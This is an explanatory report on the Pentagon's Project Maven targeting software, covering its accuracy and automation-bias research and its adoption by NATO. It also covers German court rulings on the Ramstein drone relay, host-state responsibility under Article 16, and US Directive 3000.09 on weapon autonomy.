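Since 2017, the work of American analysts who study surveillance video has changed much more than the crewing of Reaper flights, which still need three people in 2026. Software can now search the video for vehicles and equipment and mark them on the screen. The Pentagon began developing this software through Project Maven in 2017, and NATO bought a version of the resulting system in 2025. Clough's scale would give the aircraft the same score in 2017 and 2026 because the aircraft does nothing new. A scale that scores functions separately would show a large rise in autonomy in analysis and almost none in flying.

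### From drone video to a targeting system

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded the project in April 2017. His Department of Defense memorandum, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), created a team to automate or assist the processing, exploitation and dissemination (PED) of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State. The team had to organise image labelling, obtain algorithms to detect and classify objects and raise alerts, and fit the algorithms into existing systems in 90-day sprints. It started with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and soon had software in use against Islamic State.

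Robert Work wanted to reduce the analysts' workload. AIwire (2017) reported that Lieutenant General John Shanahan, a Pentagon intelligence director, said they stared at video for 6 to 11 hours at a time. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017), he said they spent 80 per cent of their time on mundane tasks. Analysts who spotted something usually typed it into a spreadsheet by hand.

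Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against military work. Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main contractor soon afterwards, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps then helped build the detection software into a much larger system, the Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers and at least 21 companies developed it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The system shows detections and friendly forces on a map, helps the user choose a target, passes the strike request up the chain of command and stores the damage assessment.

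Project Maven began with the analysis of drone video and now also supports decisions about how to act on the results. CSIS uses "Maven" for the whole programme, including the recognition software, and "Maven Smart System" for the platform that displays the software's output. People often confuse the two, but the platform's speed is a poor guide to how accurately the recognition software identifies a tank.

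### Users and status in 2026

The Maven Smart System had about 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands on 1 October, and the Coast Guard was pursuing it in November (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

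In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the system a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the budget. Palantir's contract has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that defense officials say they used the system to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran war. Drone video supplied only part of the intelligence for those strikes. US Central Command's version of the system already drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

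Users can also ask questions about the data in ordinary language through a large language model. Anthropic supplied the model, Claude, but in 2026 the company refused a contract change that would have allowed "any lawful use". The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which required contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Part of the system can therefore change for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, and an ally that had tested the earlier version would need to test the new one.

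NATO bought its version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations from SHAPE. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) notes that the allies were then in dispute with Washington over tariffs and Ukraine. The system became fully operational on 22 June 2026, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026). Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands have chosen Palantir's products for themselves, according to Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*, a Polish report based on The Times. Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces, though as NATO members they share the version at SHAPE.

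### From a labelled picture to a decision

The recognition software that Scaleout tested in Sweden runs on the drone itself. Maven works mainly on imagery that has already reached the ground. The Pentagon has not published its full design, but software of this kind generally works in seven steps:

1. **Labelling.** People draw boxes around objects in pictures and name them. Maven's training set contained at least 4 million images of military objects, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*.
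2. **Training.** The program guesses what each picture contains. A computer compares the guess with the human label and adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the error, many times over. If few of the labelled tanks have snow on them, the program will probably be poor at finding tanks in snow.
3. **Detection.** The trained program examines each video frame and draws its own boxes, each with a label and a score for confidence. It discards boxes that score below a threshold.
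4. **Tracking.** More software links the boxes from frame to frame. A lorry in view for one minute of video at 30 frames a second can produce 1,800 detections, which the tracker combines into one moving object. It can also confuse two similar lorries that pass behind the same building.
5. **Fusion.** The system compares the track with other sources, such as radar, satellite pictures and intercepted signals.
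6. **Display.** Yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue boxes mark friendly forces or places that commanders have ruled out. Once a user selects a target, the system can rank the aircraft or weapons available to strike it.
7. **Review.** An analyst accepts or rejects the label, and a commander decides what to do.

Testers check the third step by measuring how much the program's box overlaps one that a person drew. Ultralytics, which makes detection software, calls this measure intersection over union. If two boxes each measure 10 by 10 pixels and one sits 2 pixels to the right of the other, they share 80 pixels and together cover 120. The score is 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67. Many tests count anything above 0.5 as a hit.

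Soldiers at Fort Liberty in North Carolina used an early version of Maven in the summer of 2020. The program scanned satellite pictures and prompted them to confirm that it had found a tank (a decommissioned one). When they confirmed, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

An alert of this kind is at level 4 on Sheridan's scale, because the computer suggests one answer and a person decides. If nobody watches the footage without alerts, the arrangement resembles level 8, because the software has in effect decided that the footage contains nothing of interest, and a person can discover a mistake only by going back to look.

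### How an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts

Precision and recall measure a detector's errors. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of the real targets that it finds.

Precision = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

Recall = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + missed targets)

Suppose drones film 10,000 vehicles in a week, of which 10 are missile launchers. A detector that finds 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other vehicles would find 9 launchers and raise about 100 false alerts. Its recall, the share of launchers it finds, is 90 per cent, but its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is only about 8 per cent (9 of 109), even though it labels 99 per cent of all the vehicles correctly.

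This is because launchers are rare. If the same detector examined a depot where half of 10,000 vehicles were launchers, it would raise 4,500 true alerts and 50 false ones, for a precision of 99 per cent. A manufacturer that tests its product on pictures full of targets can therefore report a much higher precision than an analyst watching ordinary roads will get.

Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the false alerts from 100 to 10 but finds only 6 launchers instead of 9. Precision rises to 6 ÷ 16, or 38 per cent. The commander avoids 90 false alerts but misses three more launchers, which is worthwhile only if missing a launcher does less harm than 30 false alerts. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, makes this trade-off explicit in a test for software that detects emergencies in pictures, where a false alarm counts 20 times as much as a miss. A unit under missile attack would presumably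 want a very different ratio.

### Accuracy in practice

The best-known public figures on Maven's accuracy are from 2024. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time and only 30 per cent in snow, according to Bloomberg figures that the Kyiv Independent repeated. Maven's developers update the software often, so these figures describe an earlier version. They were also incomplete when published, covering "various types of imaging data" without giving the number of pictures or the rate of false alerts. They probably measure something like recall, but they don't measure precision.

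The drop in performance in snow is plausible. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) recounts that weather, lighting and terrain also disrupted earlier generations of image recognition. Probasco reports that soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed an algorithm getting worse when the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. This is good evidence that developers can correct such faults after users notice them. In a real operation, users might not notice them, because a tank that the software misses does not appear on the screen.

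The Pentagon does not appear to have published newer figures of the same kind. Officials and companies have since described how much faster the system makes targeting and how many people use it, but neither measures accuracy. In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which then managed the development of Maven's image-recognition models, began a pilot programme to accredit such models using a standard evaluation (DefenseScoop (2024)). If the agency published even rough results by season and terrain, outsiders could replace the figures from 2024.

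How analysts and software divide the work can matter as much as how good either is. If the 2024 figures are treated as recall, analysts find 84 per cent of the tanks and the software finds 60 per cent. If their mistakes are also independent and both search all the footage, together they miss about 6 per cent of the tanks (16 per cent of 40 per cent). An analyst who reviews only what the software has flagged cannot recover anything it missed, so he confirms about half the tanks (84 per cent of 60 per cent), or a quarter in snow. Real mistakes overlap, because a well-camouflaged tank is hard for anyone to see, so the advantage of searching twice would be smaller.

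### Following the machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It can lead people to accept a wrong answer or to overlook something because no alert sounded. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is reliable.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten more rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds an adviser then gave an answer, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser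 as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. After advice from an algorithm, people who failed every practice round changed their answer more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who passed them all.

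The curve is useful for showing how readily people followed advice, but it doesn't show how often the advice misled them, because changing an answer was often the right thing to do. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public in 9.0 per cent. The researchers' statistical model estimates that about 8 per cent of cadets and 18 per cent of the public followed the advice when it was wrong. Military training may explain the difference. The cadets also did much better in the practice rounds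 and knew more about AI, but a gap remained after the model allowed for both.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which is probably too high. They say they counted only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, making 1,180 trials, and about 44 per cent of these, or 519, included advice from an algorithm. The study counts 516, so it seems to include nearly every trial with algorithmic advice, even those in which the cadet already agreed with the algorithm and had no reason to change anything.

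The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they believed testing was unfinished. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often. Official approval of a model could therefore lead officers to trust it more than its accuracy justifies.

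Neither experiment tested whether people overlook what the software fails to flag, which may be the larger danger when there are thousands of hours of video to review. Better software could increase that danger. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An analyst who is searching for rare launchers and finds that eleven of every twelve alerts are false may instead start to dismiss the correct ones.

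### More sight or less judgement

A strong argument for the software is that it can review footage nobody would otherwise watch. CSIS recounts that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the result. An executive at the imaging company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's satellite pictures, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. A detector that finds 60 per cent of tanks is worse than a rested soldier, but much better than nothing for footage that no soldier would see. DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield* describes the US Army's V Corps using Maven in this way, as a "digital spotter" for surveillance video.

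The software also reduces the time analysts spend gathering data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Maven at the start, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves about 14 minutes for analysis. If software took over half of the gathering, an analyst could spend about four hours thinking about the same few targets, or a commander could ask the analyst to get through many times more.

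Armies have so far talked mostly about handling more targets. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. (Kahn and colleagues call this a hundredfold saving of time, but the comparison is between numbers of staff.) Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to attack or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people did that, each decision would get 72 seconds of staff time, shared among the analyst, the commander and any lawyer.

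An analyst can confirm in 72 seconds that a yellow box contains a tank, but is unlikely to establish in that time whether the tank is a wreck, whether civilians are sheltering beside it, or whether the picture is an hour old. This arrangement would still be at level 4 on Sheridan's scale, which does not measure how carefully a person approves each target.

CSIS says the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It gives good evidence that decisions are faster, but none that the quality of judgement is preserved. It reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate does not prove that review was careless, because many staffs worked in parallel and planners may have studied some of the targets for years.

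The system's logs could provide better evidence, if they record how long analysts look at each alert before accepting it and how often they reject one. A rejection rate near zero would be alarming unless the detector's precision was near 100 per cent. Commanders could also plant false detections and count how many the analysts accept, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into luggage scans. National rules, including the American targeting doctrine of 2026, determine whether anyone must run such checks.

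### What an ally can inspect

To judge a detection, an ally would need to know something about the software's training data, error rates and logs. The United States controls most of this information for its own version. A Marine Corps message calls the system "government-owned, contractor-operated", with data that belongs to the Defense Department. The American government has a real reason to withhold the training images, which may show where its drones have flown and what they can see. It has less reason to withhold error rates, although an enemy who knew, for example, that the software failed in snow would certainly use that information.

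Allies can have access to the system without learning how it works. Probasco describes a feature that limits what each user sees by role or clearance, and says it helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise. The feature lets Americans share a map without revealing the source of every mark on it. An allied officer may see a launcher's position but not the image frame, the confidence score or the name of the person who checked it.

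Ukraine received even less of the system. From 2022, the United States used Maven to send Ukraine detailed coordinates of Russian equipment, according to 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian report based on The Times. Coordinates are enough to aim a gun but do not show whether a person or a program found the target, so Ukrainian officers had to trust the American process or send a drone to look.

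NATO is better placed with its own version of Maven, because SHAPE is the customer. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) says the platform met all the command's requirements and received security accreditation for NATO's classified network. That accreditation concerns whether the system protects secrets, and the announcement gives no error rates. It also says the platform can run any AI model and names France's Mistral and America's Meta as examples. If this includes image-recognition models, an ally could supply a detector it had trained itself and whose weaknesses it already knew.

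European governments have argued more about dependence than about accuracy. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's European business, said in October 2026 that there were "no kill switches", that customers had full operational control, and that they decide whether Palantir's staff help to run the system, according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026). TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish account of the same Reuters interview, reports that in April the head of Germany's cyber command had ruled out buying Maven. He considered it unthinkable for a private company's employees to have access to a national military database.

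With full operational control, an ally could keep the system running during a dispute with Washington, but that control by itself would not show the ally when the detector fails. Reading the trained model's internal numbers would not help much either. The practical way to find failures is to test the detector on images whose contents the tester already knows. Norway could do this with its own winter footage and without American training data, if its agreement with the supplier allowed the test and it could share the results with other allies.

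Shared reports could also record when the picture was taken, which version of the model labelled it, whether an analyst confirmed the label and whether he had seen the original image. Without that record, allies can mistake one detection for two. If an American headquarters and SHAPE each send a Danish officer the position of the same launcher, he may take the reports as independent confirmation, although both came from the same uncertain software detection in a single frame of drone video.

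## The Ramstein case and the duties of host states

American drone signals pass through Ramstein, an American air base in south-west Germany, on their way between crews in the United States and aircraft thousands of miles further east. A Danish officer who doubts a detection from Maven can send an aircraft to look at the target, but Germany has no comparable check on these signals. Relatives of two men killed in Yemen spent eleven years in the German courts trying to make the German government act on the signals. The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) rejected their claim in July 2025, but it accepted that Germany can owe protection to foreigners abroad, even against an ally.

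### Why the signals pass through Germany

The drone crews sit in the United States. As DW's *US drone war* (2025) explains, Ramstein has only a relay station, which passes their commands from a fibre-optic cable to a satellite, and the pictures come back the same way. News reports often wrongly place the pilots at Ramstein. A photo caption in Reuters' *Germany's top court dismisses complaint against U.S. drone missions via Ramstein* (2025) describes the strikes as "steered from" the base, and heise's *Ramstein landmark ruling* uses similar words.

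The Earth's curvature makes the detour necessary. Alpmann Schmidt's *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025), a case summary for law students, notes that no single satellite can link the Middle East to the United States. A traditional communications satellite can be above the horizon at two places only if they are within about 160 degrees of longitude of each other. Hadramaut, the Yemeni province where the two men died, is just beyond that limit, at about 165 degrees from the drone base at Creech in Nevada.

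A second satellite could replace the cable between Nevada and Ramstein, but it would add about a quarter of a second in each direction. The cable is at least 9,000 kilometres long, and light in glass covers that distance in less than a twentieth of a second. Distance alone therefore causes a round-trip lag of about 0.6 seconds with the cable and one satellite, compared with about one second with two satellites.

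Other European countries could host such a relay equally well. If Germany closed the one at Ramstein, the United States would probably move it, at some cost and delay, and the flights would continue. That limits what a German refusal could achieve for people in Yemen, but leaves open whether Germany is responsible for what it allows while the relay is on its territory.

Ramstein also houses the headquarters of the US Air Force for Europe and Africa, with its own air operations centre. Yemen falls under a different American command, whose air operations centre was in Qatar, so the relay at Ramstein mattered more to this case than the headquarters.

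### What Berlin knew

The US Air Force told the German defence ministry about its plans for the relay station in April 2010 and again in November 2011. *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, two German law professors' analysis of the judgment (Frau and Brunner, 2026), reports that the Americans said the station would also be used to control armed drones abroad. The German side replied that it had no objections.

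The ministry therefore knew the station's purpose at least nine months before the strike in August 2012. Yet ministers told the Bundestag for years that they had no reliable information of their own about Ramstein's part in drone operations. In November 2016 the government told parliament that in August of that year the American embassy had confirmed the relay's role. The government had agreed to the station and left its use to the Americans, but none of this means that it knew about any particular strike.

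### Eleven years in court

The strike hit the village of Khashamer. One of the dead was a cleric who, according to his family, had preached against al-Qaeda. His relatives also sued in Washington, where a court dismissed the case in February 2016 without examining whether the strike was lawful. It treated that as a political question, according to the Münster court's summary in ICRC's *Germany, Germany’s Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*.

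The plaintiffs' suit, filed in Cologne in 2014, asked the court to make the German government stop the United States from using Ramstein for drone missions in Yemen. It did not seek compensation. Because the plaintiffs still feared the drones, their claim was about future flights, and they did not have to prove which route the signals had taken in 2012.

The Cologne court dismissed the suit in May 2015. *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021), from the University of Bonn's German Practice in International Law project (GPIL), reports that it did so partly on the grounds that Berlin could reasonably assume the United States was supporting Yemen's government in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, since Yemen had agreed to the strikes. If so, the more permissive rules of armed conflict applied.

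On 19 March 2019 the higher administrative court in Münster partly reversed that decision. It saw strong indications that at least some American strikes in the region broke international law, and it thought the government had not properly investigated the facts. The court did not order the government to close the relay, but required it to take suitable steps to satisfy itself that the United States used Ramstein for armed drones in Yemen only in line with international law, and to press for compliance if necessary.

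The Federal Administrative Court (BVerwG) restored the Cologne result on 25 November 2020. It held that relaying signals through German territory was too weak a link to create a duty, which would require more to happen in Germany, such as decisions about the strikes. It added that the government had done enough anyway by consulting the Americans and obtaining their assurances. On 5 April 2016, the same court had rejected a suit by a man living near the base, who wanted the government to monitor the drone missions or, if the United States refused, to forbid them. Unlike him, the Yemenis could at least argue that the drones threatened their own lives.

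### The Constitutional Court's test

Two of the relatives then complained to the Constitutional Court that Germany had failed to protect their right to life. According to the court's official headnotes, Germany always has a general mandate to uphold fundamental human rights and the core rules of the laws of war, including in cases with a foreign element. An individual can go to court only once that mandate has become a concrete duty to protect. Frau and Brunner print the headnotes with cuts, and Becker and Augustin (2025) print a shorter version in *Rechtsprechungsübersicht im Öffentlichen Recht*.

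The court derived the duty from the right to life in Article 2 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. The duty covers dangers from another state, and the court refused to limit it to Germans or to people living in Germany. It arises only when two conditions are met.

Courts require a sufficient link to German public authority. They judge this from all the circumstances, but they need a specific German contribution "of a certain weight", which can be an act or mere toleration of someone else's conduct. Frau and Brunner remark that this formula gives little guidance.

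There must also be a serious risk that the other state will systematically break the rules that protect life. Isolated breaches are not enough, and past breaches can count as evidence of future ones but do not prove them. The claimant needs strong indications that further breaches are a serious concern, not merely possible. These can come from judgments of international courts or reports by human rights organisations.

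It is unclear how many unlawful strikes would count as systematic, and the headnotes give no number. A series of mistakes by careless crews might not qualify, but a targeting rule that treated some civilians as fighters probably would, even if it led to few deaths, because every strike under it would have the same flaw.

The court also held that judges assessing the risk must give substantial weight to the legal view of the German authorities responsible for foreign and security policy, as long as that view is tenable. A view is tenable if a competent lawyer could defend it, even if it is neither correct nor the most convincing.

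### Why the claim failed

The complaint failed because the court, relying on the lower courts' findings, saw no serious risk of systematic breaches of the law. The court examined the American position on whether there was an armed conflict in Yemen, who counted as a lawful target, and how much harm to civilians an attacker may accept. It found the American reading of the law tenable and American practice consistent with that reading.

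Accounts differ on whether the Ramstein relay was a sufficient link to Germany. Frau and Brunner write that it was, because the relay plays a central role in the missions and the station was built on German soil for that purpose. osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* reports that the court left Germany's constitutional responsibility open because there was no serious risk. The complaint would have failed on either account, so it is safer to treat the link as undecided. A future claimant can argue that a relay is enough, but cannot rely on the court having already accepted that argument.

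*Court rejects German responsibility in Yemen drone case* (Jones, 2025), like Reuters, reported that Germany had not violated international law. That goes further than the headnotes, which concern a duty under the German constitution. The German court was looking for a pattern and did not decide whether the strike on Khashamer was lawful. The American court had declined to consider the question, so neither country's courts had ruled on it 13 years after the two men died.

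### An ally's word

The German government relied on repeated American assurances that activities at Ramstein complied with the law, according to *Top German Court Allows US Air Base Facility to Support Drone Attacks* (2025), a dpa report. There are practical reasons to accept such assurances. An alliance would work badly if each member demanded proof before letting another use a base. To check even a single strike, German officials would need the intelligence behind it, which the United States shares with very few people. They would then have to judge a target in a conflict where Germany is not fighting.

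Frau and Brunner add that Germany has grounds to trust the United States, because German officers know how American forces make decisions, partly from NATO exercises, and can judge whether systematic breaches are likely. The court itself referred to the trust that allies normally have in the lawfulness of each other's conduct. But a German officer at an exercise in Bavaria learns how an American headquarters approves targets under NATO rules, and learns much less about a secret campaign in Yemen with its own rules and lists of names. In a footnote, Frau and Brunner leave open whether the present American administration will change the assessment.

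The claimants' lawyer replied that all the drone data runs through Ramstein, so Germany could not treat the operations as another country's concern. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), which supported the suit, complained in *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025) that the court saw no obligation to act even though nobody disputed the base's central role. The claimants have to show a pattern across many strikes, but the United States holds the records that would show it, and the claimants know well only the strike that killed members of their own family.

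Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) objects to the court's deference to the German government. The court based the duty on international law but left the interpretation of that law largely to the government the duty is meant to bind. In practice, the German government accepts the US government's account of its own conduct, and the judges accept the German government's view of that conduct if they find it tenable.

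The claimants' lawyer, Andreas Schüller, was more hopeful. He told Table.Media's *'Ramstein proceedings'* (2025) that courts can now review breaches of international law, even if the hurdles are high. The next case did little to support him. A Palestinian living in Gaza challenged German licences for arms exports to Israel. On 3 February 2026, the Federal Constitutional Court held his complaint inadmissible because he had not adequately shown a violation of his right to a legal remedy (BVerfG 2026). The court confirmed its Ramstein approach. It also held that the state's obligations generally do not entitle an individual to a specific measure, according to ECCHR's *German Federal Constitutional Court dismisses constitutional complaint against arms exports to Israel* (2026). Frau and Brunner found it surprising that the court again invoked Germany's reliability as an ally, since Israel is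 not in NATO and has no alliance treaty with Germany. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* criticises the lack of public information needed to review such decisions.

The Münster court's order left Germany a middle course between trusting the United States blindly and supervising every strike. Germany could ask the United States for its legal basis for strikes in each country, a yearly count of armed flights that used the relay, and the result of any inquiry into reported civilian deaths. None of this would reveal a source or a future target. The United States could still give false answers, but specific answers are easier to check against the findings of journalists and investigators than a general assurance is.

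### Article 16 and three kinds of help

In international law, Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility makes a state responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if the helper knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. The British parliamentary inquiry into drones applied this rule to intelligence passed to the United States. The International Law Commission adopted the Articles in 2001. They are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as customary law in 2007.

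The commission adds in its commentary that the help must contribute significantly to the wrongful act, though it need not be essential, and that the helper must intend to facilitate the act. Lawyers disagree about the intent requirement, which does not appear in the article, because a state that helps for the sake of an alliance rarely wants the wrongful act as well. Under a less demanding reading, a state intends what it knows will follow from its help.

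Article 16 and the German constitutional test can lead to different results. The constitutional duty arises only if there is a risk of systematic breaches in the future, whereas one unlawful strike that another state has already committed is enough under Article 16. But Article 16 governs relations between states, so a relative of someone killed in a strike cannot normally sue on it directly.

A relay that carries a crew's commands probably contributes significantly to a strike, even if the United States could have built it elsewhere. The case against Germany is weaker on knowledge, because Germany knows that the station serves armed drones but not which aircraft is about to fire, or at whom. A specific warning would change that. For example, if investigators showed Germany that the United States was deliberately striking funerals and Germany kept the relay open, it could hardly claim ignorance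 of the next such strike.

The commission had a German precedent on lending bases. In 1958 the Soviet Union accused West Germany of taking part in an attack by letting American aircraft use its airfields during the intervention in Lebanon. West Germany denied that the American action was unlawful, but in the commission's view it seemed to accept that lending territory for an unlawful use of force would itself be wrongful. A host can also observe more at a runway than at a relay, because it can count the aircraft and see whether they carry missiles.

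**Passing on surveillance.** A state that gives an ally pictures from its own drones may come closest to sharing responsibility for a strike, even if it hosts no foreign soldiers. Its analysts know what they have sent, and often why the ally wanted it. Sending the coordinates of a house where a named man sleeps contributes far more directly to a strike than hosting a cable does.

In each of these cases, the act must be wrongful for the state that carries it out. The United States, for instance, is not bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, so a state that helped with a US strike that conflicted only with the convention would not be responsible under Article 16. The helping state might still have broken its own obligations.

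### Italy's consent at Sigonella

Germany accepted the relay once and has not had to approve the flights that use it. Italy has kept more control over the armed American drones at Sigonella, the Sicilian base that also houses NATO's jointly owned fleet. In January 2016 Italy agreed to let them fly missions over North Africa, mainly to protect American special forces in Libya. Officials told the press about the arrangement the following month. The missions had to be defensive, and Italy's defence minister said the government would decide on each request separately.

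The word "defensive" can cover drone flights that support an attack. If American commandos raid a house in Libya and a drone from Sigonella fires at men who are shooting at them, the drone defends the commandos but also makes their attack safer to carry out. An Italian official who approves the flight as "force protection" may not know whether the operation it will protect is an attack.

The basic agreement of 1954 on American bases in Italy remains secret, but a public memorandum of 1995 includes a model for the arrangements at each base. Under that model, the American commander has full command over American personnel, equipment and operations but must tell the Italian commander in advance about significant activities. The Italian commander can stop anything that clearly endangers life or public health, though this power seems better suited to local hazards, such as a fuel leak, than to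 strikes in another country.

The organisation supporting the Yemeni claimants also used Italy's freedom of information law to request the agreements on drones at Sigonella, but the Italian authorities refused to release them. Outsiders therefore know of a case-by-case veto mostly from what ministers and officials have chosen to say. They cannot check how much Italy learns about a mission before it answers, how often it has refused, or whether silence counts as consent.

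A government that can veto each flight has more control over the missions and more responsibility for them. If Italy approves a mission after learning its purpose, it will struggle to claim later that it did not know the circumstances. Germany's looser arrangement protects Berlin better under Article 16, so host states have an uncomfortable incentive to ask less about the missions. Some lawyers would argue that deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge, but the text of the article does not settle whether it does.

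The 2016 arrangement covered armed drones. Unarmed American Global Hawks had already been flying from Sigonella for years, and their images could help to choose a target for an aircraft from another base. If Italy checks only whether a drone is armed, it will miss that contribution.

### Surveillance that never leads to a strike

Verfassungsblog's *Vertrauen und Vertretbarkeit* (2025) describes the ruling as important well beyond drones because it confirms that Germany can owe duties to foreigners abroad. The ruling probably changes little for flights that only conduct surveillance, since the court based the duty on the right to life and surveillance alone does not kill. Frau and Brunner expect the reasoning to extend to other elementary rights. They name physical integrity and the ban on torture but do not mention privacy. This extension could cover a drone that follows a man so that an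 ally's agents can seize and torture him.

People who live under drones sometimes describe the constant noise and fear as an injury in itself. A claimant could argue that this violates the right to physical integrity, which the same article of the Basic Law protects. The claimant would still need to show a systematic breach of international law, and no treaty clearly forbids a state from filming villages in another country from the air with that country's permission.

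In 2020 the Constitutional Court held that the Basic Law binds Germany's foreign intelligence service when it intercepts the communications of foreigners abroad. Because the German state was carrying out this surveillance itself, nobody had to prove that it had a duty to restrain an ally. The same reasoning could apply to a German military drone that collected phone signals over Mali, or to German analysts who worked on the results. It would not apply to an American drone merely because its video passed through a cable in Rhineland-Palatinate.

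The hardest cases will be those in which nobody can tell at the time what the surveillance is for. Frau and Brunner list passing on reconnaissance results among the problems they expect law students to meet next. Suppose an unarmed American drone uses the Ramstein relay to film a house in Yemen for a week, harming nobody. Two months later, a missile from a ship destroys the house at an hour the planners chose by studying the family's movements in the video. The relay then contributed to the strike, although no armed drone used it. To prove that in court, the family would need the American record of which video the planners had watched.

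## What American, British and NATO rules require of unarmed drones

The main American policy on military autonomy, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets conditions for weapons that can choose their own targets. It does not cover unarmed drones, even one that films a house for a week before another weapon destroys it. NATO and British rules on artificial intelligence cover far more systems, including unarmed ones, but contain less that outsiders can check.

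### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". It counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of one model. The ALMA attack drone in the Swedish trial of January 2026 would count as autonomous, because people ranked the types of target and the drone picked the vehicle.

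Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon's software may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision and does not require the operator to see the original image, so an operator who takes a few seconds to approve a target boxed on a screen has selected it under the definition.

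Both kinds of weapon must allow the people who command and operate them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The phrase dates from the directive's first version, in 2012, and the Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 version also did not explain it. American officials have argued that no single level suits every weapon. For example, a ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, while planners may study a bunker for weeks.

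Other parts of the directive make the phrase more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request the operator's input. Its controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, and must give clear feedback on the system's status. Testers can check these requirements, but they cannot check whether the level of judgment is "appropriate" until someone defines that word.

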